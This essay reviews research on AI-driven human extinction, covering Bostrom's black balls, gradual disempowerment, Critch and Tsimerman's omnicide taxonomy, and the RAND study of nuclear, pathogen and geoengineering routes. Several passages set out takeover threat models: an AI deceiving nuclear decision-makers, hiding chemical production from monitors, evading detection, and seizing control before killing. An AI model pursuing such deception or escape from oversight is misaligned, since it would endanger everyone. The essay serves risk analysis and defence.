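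There is also an argument for going faster. Clancy describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety. In the model, faster growth makes each year more dangerous, but it may also shorten the dangerous period if people spend the extra wealth on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risks. In that scenario, faster growth only makes the risk of extinction build up faster.

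Clancy estimates that, if there were no danger of ending civilisation, the benefits of science would outweigh the harm unless new biological dangers killed more than about 0.15% of people a year, which is 12 million people today. Forecasts of harm that wouldn't end civilisation are well below that, so whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends on the risk of extinction. Clancy compares estimates of that risk from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, half of them experts on particular risks and half superforecasters, people with good records on short-term predictions. He calculates that the experts' estimate of the yearly extinction risk was 140 times the superforecasters' estimate, and he leans towards the superforecasters.

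### If some fields are more dangerous than others

A single q for all of science is unrealistic. Suppose that 9,900 of the next 10,000 discoveries are in fields that cannot produce a black ball, and the other 100 are in a field where q is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is still about 9.5%, but governments could remove all of it by restricting 1% of research. The risk also depends on which fields AI speeds up. An AI that made the safe fields a hundred times as productive without speeding up the dangerous one would add no risk.

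Kent makes this kind of distinction in physics. He sees no plausible reason to expect particle physics to yield a new way of releasing energy, because neither its progress since the 1930s nor any serious current theory points to one. He thinks new physics could more plausibly lead to much more powerful computers, and gives about a 1% chance that new kinds of quantum measurement will do so in the medium term. Such computers could make AI far more capable, though they wouldn't be weapons themselves. Kent would therefore prefer humans to make the discovery while they still design AI systems, rather than leave it to an AI that designs itself.

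In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random. Technologies build on one another, so Ćirković proposes that researchers map which ones lead to which, identify the catastrophic ones (Bostrom's "black balls") and avoid developing them. He compares this to a car mechanic finding a fault without knowing every detail of every part.

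Bostrom accepts that there may be hints of a technology's danger before it is invented, and he favours "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. But no invention has yet destroyed the civilisation that made it, so forecasters have no past cases to learn from. Ćirković considers the objection that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to existing knowledge. He replies that sceptics have often been wrong about what is impossible. A map of those links could still help governments choose which fields to watch, even if it missed the discovery itself. It could also help an attacker, and Bostrom warns that assessing risks can itself spread dangerous information.

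### Most devastating technologies would leave survivors

A technology can be a black ball in Bostrom's sense without coming close to killing everyone. He roughly guesses that if a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be about equally likely to let them kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. On that guess, only one in five such technologies would let one person cause extinction. If q is 1 in 100,000 for all five levels of severity combined, then 10,000 discoveries carry an extinction risk of about 2% instead of 9.5%.

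Even one in five may be too high. In Bostrom's scenario of easy nuclear weapons, the destruction might stop once society is too damaged for anyone to build another bomb. The same limit applies to any weapon that people have to keep making, because the attacks destroy the workshops and supplies that the attackers need. It does not apply to something that spreads by itself. The discoveries that are most worrying for extinction are therefore a small part of what Bostrom calls black balls, and a cheap bomb is probably not among them.

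Nielsen replies that survivors of an attack that killed 90% or 99% of people would remain in danger from war and failed infrastructure. That danger makes their survival uncertain, but it does not come close to showing that they would die out. Nielsen also says that he uses "xrisk" (existential risk) as shorthand for a range that includes disasters with billions of survivors, so his essay supports concern about catastrophe more strongly than concern about extinction.

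### Institutions and defences

Nielsen thinks the best sceptical response is that people will deal with problems as they appear, as they usually have before. In an earlier essay, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023), he recalls worrying as a teenager about overpopulation, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. Overpopulation has largely faded as a threat, and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, largely dealt with the ozone hole. He came to see a kind of arrogance in pessimism, because people easily confuse not knowing a solution with there being none. In his postscript, he adds that people in 5000 BCE would probably have expected ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, but laws and governments improved too.

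Nielsen doubts that institutions can keep up with superintelligence. Even experts can misjudge a sudden advance. Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Bostrom adds that international agreements can take decades, while the time between a dangerous publication and its first misuse could be days or even hours. Protecting the ozone layer was much easier, because the damage built up slowly and nobody wanted to cause it.

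AI could also speed up defence. To include this in the toy model, suppose that a ruinous discovery is dangerous only until someone finds a defence, and that until then it has a 5% chance of being used each year. If the defence takes 20 years, the chance of use is about 64%, and 10,000 discoveries carry a total risk of 6.2%. If AI cuts the delay to two years, the chance of use falls to about 10% and the total risk to about 1%. But if AI also makes the weapon so much easier to build that the yearly chance of use rises to 40%, the chance of use within those two years is again 64%, which cancels the benefit of the faster defence.

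So even if AI helps both sides, it makes us safer only if it shortens the delay by more than it raises the chance of an attack, and some weapons may have no good defence at all. Nielsen's example of an unequal contest is fire. One person can start a fire at no cost and cause millions or even billions of dollars of damage. In 2014 the United States spent an estimated $273 billion on fire protection, about five times the $55 billion it still lost to fire, but this protection works well enough that cities don't regularly burn down.

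Bostrom's solution is much better policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI watches for suspicious behaviour. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, treat Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign that an uncritical approach to security can lead to surveillance of the whole planet. They also worry that a powerful elite could present its own interests as those of humanity. A commenter on the forum post *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replies that critics often misread Bostrom, who says that mass surveillance would be necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous technology existed. In the paper, Bostrom does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

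Ćirković thinks surveillance could even add to the danger. He argues that totalitarian rule makes some of its victims want to destroy everything, so a surveillance state might enlarge the group it was meant to control. These criticisms are about the harms of the proposed protections, and a black ball could exist even if every protection against it were unacceptable.

### How a well-aligned AI could raise the risk

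If the danger comes from knowledge, making AI obedient or well-meaning doesn't remove it. An aligned AI could refuse to design a weapon and still make a basic scientific discovery that somebody else turns into one. Refusals are also easy to undo when a model is public. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to make it far more helpful with dangerous biology. If one group knows how to build an aligned superintelligence, other groups can use the same ideas to build one with different limits or none.

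Nielsen goes further and argues that alignment research speeds up the whole process. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano helped develop the method partly to make AI safer. It also made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which drew money into the race to build superintelligence. Nielsen fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

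Alignment researchers have several answers. Christiano defended his work in a 2023 essay, which Nielsen admires for its honesty but thinks only partly addresses the acceleration. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, argues that the first superintelligence may end up as a singleton, a single power with no serious rivals. Its goals would then determine what happens, so alignment would be the right thing to work on after all. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) supports this with Bostrom's distinction between risks that build up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable state and risks that come all at once with a single event, such as the creation of superintelligence. If humanity got through that event safely, the superintelligence might prevent all later existential risks, including black balls.

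Nielsen answers that alignment is still only one part of safety, and that companies will pay for it anyway because customers want it. He compares it to a swimmer's arm strength, which helps up to a point but won't win races if the swimmer trains nothing else. He thinks alignment work has probably made a singleton less likely but brought it closer, though he admits that the question is very complicated. He would rather see more people work on governance and on defences outside the AI companies, but he notes that this work also increasingly relies on AI and so probably strengthens those companies.

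In the toy model, whether alignment work lowers the total risk depends on how much it speeds up discovery. Suppose that without alignment work, the risk that a rogue AI kills everyone is 10%, and scientists make 1,000 discoveries before good defences exist. With q at 1 in 100,000, the total risk is 10.9%. Suppose alignment work cuts the rogue risk to 2%. If it also raises the number of discoveries made before the defences exist to 10,000, the total is 11.3%, slightly worse than without it. If it only doubles that number to 2,000, the total falls to 3.9%. With these numbers, Nielsen's fear would come true only if alignment research caused a nearly tenfold increase in such discoveries. His account of ChatGPT makes some acceleration plausible, but it gives no reason to expect one that large.

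## The view that familiar things could combine in a way nobody planned

A route to extinction could be unforeseen even if it involved none of the new discoveries that worry Bostrom and Nielsen. On August 14, 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio power company's control room. Nearby power lines sagged into trees and shut down, the operators didn't notice in time, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Engineers already knew about software faults and overgrown trees, but nobody had planned for the combination that occurred that afternoon.

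In the blackout, familiar things interacted, and one failure caused the next. Harms can also accumulate, as greenhouse gases do when billions of people each add a little. Or people can become so dependent on something that they can't live without it. Such routes are hard to foresee because there are far more combinations than parts. A list of 30 known dangers contains 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and 142,506 groups of five. Most of those groups are probably no worse than their parts, but nobody could study them all.

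### How small disruptions could add up to a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" kind, a superintelligence causes one abrupt, enormous event, as in the paperclip story. In the "accumulative" kind, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

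She breaks the accumulative path into four steps. It begins with local disturbances, such as a bug in one AI model. These spread because other systems rely on the faulty output. Then they amplify one another, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Finally, society reaches a threshold at which even a modest shock can make it collapse.

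Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

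In a toy model, society can survive either of two changes but collapse if both happen. Suppose that new disruptions add 10 points of damage to society each year, that people repair 20% of the existing damage each year, and that society collapses at 100 points. Damage then settles at 50 points, where repairs match the new damage. If AI raises the new damage to 18 points a year, the total settles at 90. If AI instead lowers the repair rate to 15%, perhaps because fewer people understand the systems they use, the total settles at about 67. But if both happen, damage heads towards 120 points and passes 100 in the eighth year, a collapse that researchers would miss if they tested each change separately.

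### An economy that stops feeding people

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society collapses because its systems fail. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a future in which the economy keeps working but no longer serves people. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort it into five categories, which they consider exhaustive, by who intends it: states, institutions, individuals, AI itself or nobody.

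Their example of unintentional omnicide begins in 2026, when language models take over business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people come to see them as friends. Some countries give robots legal rights, and politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, which later run for office. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do nearly all valuable work and become the main consumers and a majority of voters. Landowners then find that solar panels and other infrastructure for machines pay better than crops. Food runs short, and pollution that doesn't harm machines increases. Machines kill the people who protest violently, and within a few years most of the others starve.

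The switch from crops to solar panels has some basis in today's economics. At typical prices, a hectare of panels already produces electricity worth roughly 30 times as much as the wheat from a hectare of farmland. Solar farms haven't replaced agriculture because panels are expensive, demand for electricity is limited, and people pay more for food as it becomes scarce. The scenario therefore depends on a machine economy that uses an enormous amount of energy, and on people being too poor to outbid it for land. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to survive.

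But people could live without wages if they owned shares in the companies that run the machines, or if governments taxed those companies and gave everyone an income. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, few people own robots and the robots outvote everyone else, so neither solution is available. The outcome therefore depends largely on a political decision to give robots the vote, because humans who kept control of elections could vote to protect farmland however little they earned.

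### Losing influence a little at a time

In the 2025 conference paper *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose political power even if AI systems never get the vote. They call this "gradual disempowerment". A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it were funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, it would have much less reason to listen to them. AI could also give states more influence over culture, making it harder for people to organise against them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

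Oil-rich states are a partial test of this argument. Several Gulf monarchies depend little on taxing their citizens' work and give them little say in government, which fits the argument, but they also give them generous benefits. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy. So income that doesn't depend on citizens may weaken representation, but it doesn't automatically lead a state to let people starve. The comparison is imperfect because the rulers of these countries are human and still need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials.

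Humanity could lose control without anyone seizing power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes that loss as the sum of many local decisions to delegate, which are often sensible on their own. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of RAND propose a way to measure that sum using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their model treats decisions as made by coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can together settle the matter, and minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

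For example, in a committee of five people that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten all-human groups of three that could do so. If an AI replaces one member, four of those groups remain, and if AIs replace two, only one remains. Replacing a third member looks no different from the earlier replacements, but it leaves no all-human majority and lets the AIs outvote the humans whenever the AIs agree.

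Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They find three ways for AI to reduce human agency: removing people from decisions, adding AIs to the deciding groups, or controlling which options people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls the third the most subtle, because people would never know what the AI had left out. For example, a committee of five humans could keep all its votes and still choose only from an AI's shortlist.

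In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. This result concerns the structure of decisions, and it would apply equally to a small group of human dictators. It doesn't show how close any real government is to that point, and neither would evidence that individuals rely too much on chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real AI use, looks at harms such as distorted perceptions of reality, and describes gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem.

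### What would kill the last survivors?

People can lose their influence and stay alive, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction. Moon and Boudreaux make no claim about extinction. Kulveit and colleagues argue that human flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources, so a permanent loss of influence could plausibly lead to extinction or something similar.

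The boldest claim comes from Critch (2024), in *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech*. He estimates about a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first human-level AIs and die out as a result. He estimates a further 50% chance of extinction through what he calls "industrial dehumanization", in which people gradually hand the economy to machines and then die from pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three. In most of those scenarios, he expects the last humans to die between 2040 and 2050.

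| Work | How the process ends | What people die of |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Extinction or a collapse without recovery | War and the failure of vital systems |
| Critch and Tsimerman | All or almost all humans are dead | Mostly starvation |
| Critch | Every human is dead | Pollution, exhausted resources or war |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Permanent loss of influence, and plausibly extinction | Loss of the resources they need |
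| Moon and Boudreaux | Permanent loss of collective agency | Outside the model |

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but COVID-19 reached almost every country and killed well under 1% of the world's population. The people most likely to survive a collapse also depend least on global connections. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, for example, refuse contact with outsiders and would be largely unaffected if every bank and power station failed.

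Starvation through poverty has a similar limit. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, about a million people died while merchants continued to export food, so markets can move food away from starving people. But most of the population survived, and more than a million people emigrated. Subsistence farmers and foragers don't need to buy food. To kill everyone, the machine economy would have to take nearly all usable land or poison the environment almost everywhere.

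The industrial system would also have to keep running throughout. If war and blackouts destroyed the machines, pollution and the demand for land would fall too, which would help any survivors. The kind of collapse Kasirzadeh describes could therefore interrupt the process Critch fears. His route to extinction is more complete than hers, but it relies on an industrial system that keeps growing long after it has stopped serving people.

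Critch thinks people may fail to stop this process because between 1% and 10% of them will tolerate the replacement of humanity by AI and gain power as it continues. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, some of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. Those conversations show that some AI developers hold this attitude, but they are weak evidence that such people would prevail. One commenter on Critch's post replied that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power.

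Another commenter thought the slow route was redundant, since technology capable of replacing the whole human economy would probably also provide much faster ways to kill everyone. Critch agreed that a faster route was more likely if extinction were complete within a decade, but his forecast runs to 2050.

Humanity could also die out without anyone being killed, if people stopped having enough children. Critch and Tsimerman leave this possibility aside. Extinction this way would be very slow unless births stopped almost completely. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to shrink to one.

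### Would there be time to correct it?

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could deal with the problems of a slow process as they emerge, whereas a takeover might become apparent only when it was too late. Its guess is that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

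In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as political resistance. In the toy model, if people reacted to the growing damage by raising the repair rate back to 20% before the collapse, the total would settle at 90 points and society would survive.

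Jedlička's examples of people resisting technology that threatens their livelihoods include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The machines stayed, and he accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect. He also accepts that humanity's past success in correcting its mistakes doesn't guarantee success against something more intelligent.

His point about differences between countries is more relevant to extinction. He expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. If the world had ten independent regions, each with a 50% chance of letting its people die out, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 1 in 1,000. But the regions wouldn't be fully independent, because pollution crosses borders, and a country that kept its farms and human workers might be too weak to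 defend them against neighbours that had automated everything.

The main reply to all this is that people may lose the ability to respond before they need it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which institutions treat human judgment as inefficient and delegate more to AI, and people lose the skills to judge for themselves until they can no longer challenge the AI's decisions. Boudreaux adds that AIs in control would have to choose to give power back, and that removing them from every institution would be costly and complicated.

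In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people protest only after they have lost their jobs and their majority at the polls. Strikes and tax revolts work because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, so they would do little to an economy run by machines. The chance to correct course therefore ends when people lose that leverage, which could be years before anyone goes hungry. Moon and Boudreaux recommend a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions. They also want organisations to check whether they could put people back in charge, and to keep the expertise to do so.

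## The view that the dangerous routes are few and can be listed

Kasirzadeh's collapse and Critch's machine economy both leave open how the last scattered survivors would die. Some researchers think extinction is so hard to bring about that only a few routes could lead to it, and that people can list, study and guard against those routes. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND tried to do this in their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

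### What the RAND team set out to test

Vermeer, a physical scientist, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Forecasters often put the chance of extinction by AI between 0% and 10% by 2100, and his team doubted that such numbers were much use to policymakers. Instead, they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, and set aside whether it would want to.

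The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario "in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought that humans were too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. A single sound scenario would prove them wrong, so the three sceptics were looking for evidence against their own view. But finding none wouldn't have proved that people are safe, only that three people hadn't thought of a workable scenario. The hypothesis also covers only scenarios that somebody can describe, so it could be true even if there were a route that nobody has conceived.

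The team studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change because people commonly see them as existential risks. The choice suited RAND, which is known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe, and researchers have studied all three risks for decades. But the team didn't search for every possible means of killing. Vermeer mentions nanotechnology only as something other people predict, and none of the three cases relies on technology that people can't yet describe.

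### What the team found

The nine nuclear states have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that if an AI launched all of them, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter (cooling caused by smoke that blocks sunlight) would most likely leave survivors. People live too far apart for the bombs to hit them all. If each warhead destroyed everything within 7 kilometres, which is an overestimate for most of them, together they would destroy about 1.8 million square kilometres, or 1.2% of the world's land. Smoke and fallout would reach much further, but the team found that there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and that the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. This comparison is only mildly reassuring, because less ash might also be enough to cause human extinction.

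The RAND team considered three ways for AI to bring about a nuclear attack. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain control of weapons without permission. The team reports finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

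Other researchers disagree about nuclear war. A *Lancet* study from October 2026 covers 17 global threats. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reports that, according to the study, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI could each end humanity this century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that both are unlikely. So people who agree that a danger belongs on the list may still disagree about whether it could kill everybody.

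Pathogens worried the RAND team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought that a deliberate attack could probably be lethal to nearly everyone it reached. The main difficulty would be killing the people it didn't reach, because communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. The AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

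Their most surprising result came from geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate on a large scale. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone even if AI sped it up, because people could move to places that stayed habitable, if necessary near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They also wrote that it was unclear what AI would contribute, so the result is clearer evidence that humans could go extinct this way than that AI could cause it.

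### Combined attacks

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that none of these scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely hard to carry out. They also recognised that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

If a pathogen left 800,000 people alive and a later disaster killed 99% of them, the remaining 8,000 would be barely above Vermeer's minimum of a few thousand, and they might live in small groups that never meet. This calculation treats the two disasters as unrelated, but many people would have survived the pathogen because they lived somewhere remote, which would also protect them from many other dangers. The 99% is therefore probably too high for a disaster that has to spread to reach people, though not for one that changes the climate everywhere.

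### The four capabilities

The team decided that an AI trying to cause extinction would need all of the following:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.
4. The ability to survive and keep operating without humans to maintain it.

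The last item is on the list because an AI that killed most people would also kill the people who run its power stations and data centres, and it would still have to deal with the survivors.

The four capabilities probably aren't independent. If each had a 10% chance of appearing in some future AI, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000 if they were independent, but closer to 1 in 100 if the last three came together, as they might in an AI that was good enough at planning and at controlling machines. Another RAND paper warns policymakers that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Such robots would give an AI both physical control and a way to manage without people. Vermeer himself thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

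### What any route would need

The RAND cases suggest an argument that also covers routes nobody has thought of. Any means of extinction must reach people wherever they live, outlast their efforts to protect themselves, use materials and energy that exist, and keep working after society has failed. Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki argue along these lines in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, saying that anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and that evidence for one step doesn't count as evidence for the rest.

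If these requirements are strict, most discoveries could not lead to extinction, however clever or harmful they were. How strict the requirements are depends on the technology.

Any technology that caused human extinction would, by definition, have to reach everyone. Suppose there are 1,000 communities that could each survive alone, and an attacker has to destroy them one by one. To have even a 50% chance of killing everyone, the attacker would need a 99.93% chance of success against each community. Dispersal is therefore an excellent defence against bombs, but it is no defence against a change to something that all the communities share, such as the air or the climate. The gases in the RAND study, for example, would affect everyone at once, so nobody would have to find the survivors.

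**Outlasting countermeasures.** People can respond only to a danger they have noticed. In the pathogen case, communities isolate themselves because they see other people dying. If an unfamiliar technology did its damage before anyone saw the effects, there would be no response for it to outlast. People would also have no specific defence against it, such as a vaccine, though they would still have general defences such as distance, shelters and stored food. This requirement is therefore easier for an unknown technology to meet than for the three that the RAND team studied, but it still applies.

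**Materials and energy.** Undiscovered technologies must obey the same physical laws as familiar ones, but they could need very different amounts of material and energy. Someone who took ten years to make 300 million tonnes of a gas would have to produce about 82,000 tonnes every day, which would be very hard to hide. Something that copies itself could start much smaller. One gram would grow past 300 million tonnes after 49 doublings if it never ran out of energy and raw materials. In practice, living things always run out. Some bacteria can double in less than an hour, yet no species has ever covered the planet.

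The ability to keep working after society fails matters mainly for attackers who must keep attacking. An AI hunting the last survivors would need electricity, repairs and spare parts for years, but a gas that stays in the air for centuries needs no further help once released. The RAND report reflects this difference. Its general list of four capabilities includes surviving without human maintainers, but its minimum requirements for the geoengineering route do not. According to The Sociable's summary, those are organising chemical production on a huge scale, concealing it, and having extinction as an objective.

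The need for an objective doesn't apply to every unknown technology either. Bostrom gives the example of a physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet, and Critch and Tsimerman describe unintentional omnicide.

This narrows the search for dangerous routes but doesn't complete it. The technologies that would most easily meet the requirements for causing extinction either spread by themselves or change something everyone depends on. Researchers can look for those two features in a new field before they know what discoveries it will produce.

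### If the takeover comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three fields. It also describes the team's method as trying to look inside the mind of something far more intelligent than they are. That is a little unfair, because the team was working out what three kinds of weapon could do, whatever an AI might choose. But three cases can't establish Vermeer's general conclusion that it would be very hard for AI "to get rid of us all".

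The Observatory's other objection is that an AI could first take control while killing very few people, and then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. People who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in May 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. A reply beneath the essay adds that the AI would have no reason to hurry, because it might have billions of years.

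A takeover would remove several of the obstacles that the RAND team relied on. An AI that ruled the world would not have to hide a chemical industry from inspectors, and it could add to the existing 12,000 nuclear warheads. It could take its time locating remote communities, and it could prevent the survivors of one attack from preparing for the next. It would still need robots or obedient people to do the work, and a reason to kill everyone once nobody could threaten it.

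The Rotterdam example is weaker than the percentage makes it seem. A German army was already inside the country, and Germany was threatening to bomb other cities, so the 1,150 deaths are a poor measure of the force that led to the surrender. The Dutch also surrendered because they expected most people to live. A population that knew surrender meant death would have no reason to stop fighting, so an AI planning extinction would have to conceal its purpose. Germany's control lasted only five years, until Allied armies ended it, and an AI would need to leave no outside power able to end its control.

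If a takeover came first, the killing might not require any new discovery. The Observatory points out that governments with full control over a population have committed genocide with very simple technology. So its argument is a good reason to doubt that the RAND cases cover the whole danger, but it gives little support to the idea of an unknown weapon. The unforeseen part might instead be how the AI took power. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculations would do little to settle the matter.

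### How limited are an AI's tools?

A commenter on the Observatory's essay replied that even a superhuman AI "would only have a limited set of tools" for causing a mass extinction, and wanted the critics to start by naming a strategy that the RAND team had missed. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* similarly argues that a superintelligent AI would have to overcome many physical limits before it could cause extinction, and that these limits create natural checkpoints where researchers can reduce the risk.

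The commenter is right that the tools are limited. An AI can't create energy from nothing or move matter faster than light. But people can know that a set is limited without being able to list its contents. Chemists often estimate that about 10^60 small molecules of the kind used in medicines could exist, and they have made only a tiny fraction of them. Almost all the rest are presumably useless as weapons, but nobody has checked them. Physical limits are most useful when they rule out a whole class of methods. For example, a weapon that kills only at close range can't cause extinction unless somebody or something carries it to every inhabited place.

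Asking critics for a specific strategy is reasonable, but their silence is weak evidence that none exists if people who know of one keep quiet. The RAND team had already found a candidate strategy.

### The route that the RAND team found

The geoengineering case is a problem for both sides. Most public discussion of extinction by AI is about pathogens, nuclear war and hostile machines, and few people had discussed heat-trapping gases as a weapon. A team of three found this route while examining just three threats. If the list was that easy to extend, it was probably incomplete before they started and may still be. The route needed no new science, because chemists already understood the gases and factories could already make them, but nobody had asked how much it would take to kill everyone.

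But naming the route let the team estimate how much gas it would take, compare that amount with existing industry, and see that an attacker would have to get past international monitoring. Vermeer now recommends restricting such chemicals, along with reducing nuclear arsenals and improving surveillance for pandemics. People who favour lists can say that this is how the method should work, with each search turning an unforeseen route into one that governments can guard against.

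Two teams could estimate how many routes such searches still miss by using a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The teams would each list routes without consulting the other, then count how many appear on both lists. Suppose each team lists ten. If eight routes are on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8, or 12.5. The teams have found 12 between them, so they have probably missed very few. If only four are on both lists, the estimated total is 25, and the teams have found 16 of them.

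The estimate would probably be too low, because experts read the same books and tend to think of the same dangers. It would also leave out any route that depends on an undiscovered fact, since neither team could have listed it. The method could still show that a list was badly incomplete, but a low estimate wouldn't prove that nothing was missing.

### Complete lists and useful lists

Some lists are complete by logic, such as Critch and Tsimerman's five categories of omnicide, which depend on who intends the killing. They assign an event that fits several categories to the first of them. Nothing can fall outside the list, as long as only people, their organisations and AI can intend anything.

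Such a list is complete because it leaves out the physical means. If someone killed everybody with a weapon nobody can now imagine, the event would go under "individuals", and Critch and Tsimerman's classification would not need to change. The stories they use to illustrate each category do involve physical means, but mostly familiar ones. In their example for states, two countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically whenever an enemy crosses certain lines, and a minor violation grows into a world war. In the example for institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps a vaccine for its own staff, hoping to bargain with it.

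Neither story ends in extinction in the strict sense. The drone war kills "almost all humans", and the company's pathogen kills most of them. Their definition of omnicide includes such events but excludes extinction through falling birth rates, so a complete list of omnicides isn't a list of routes to extinction.

Lists of dangers by type are more specific, and someone has to decide what to include. RAND's 2024 assessment for the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act covers six threats and hazards, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war, even though AI could help cause either of the other two. Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also covers six, selected from commonly discussed risks. Chin included three of them because AI companies already test for them, and says that how researchers sort such risks seems "fairly subjective".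 One earlier paper that Chin reviews has a category for harms that nobody has identified yet. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* also allows for unknown dangers by including wars made worse by new weapons "more destructive than nuclear weapons".

| List | What it contains | Where an unknown technology would go |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Tsimerman | Killing intended by nobody, states, institutions, individuals or AI | In any category |
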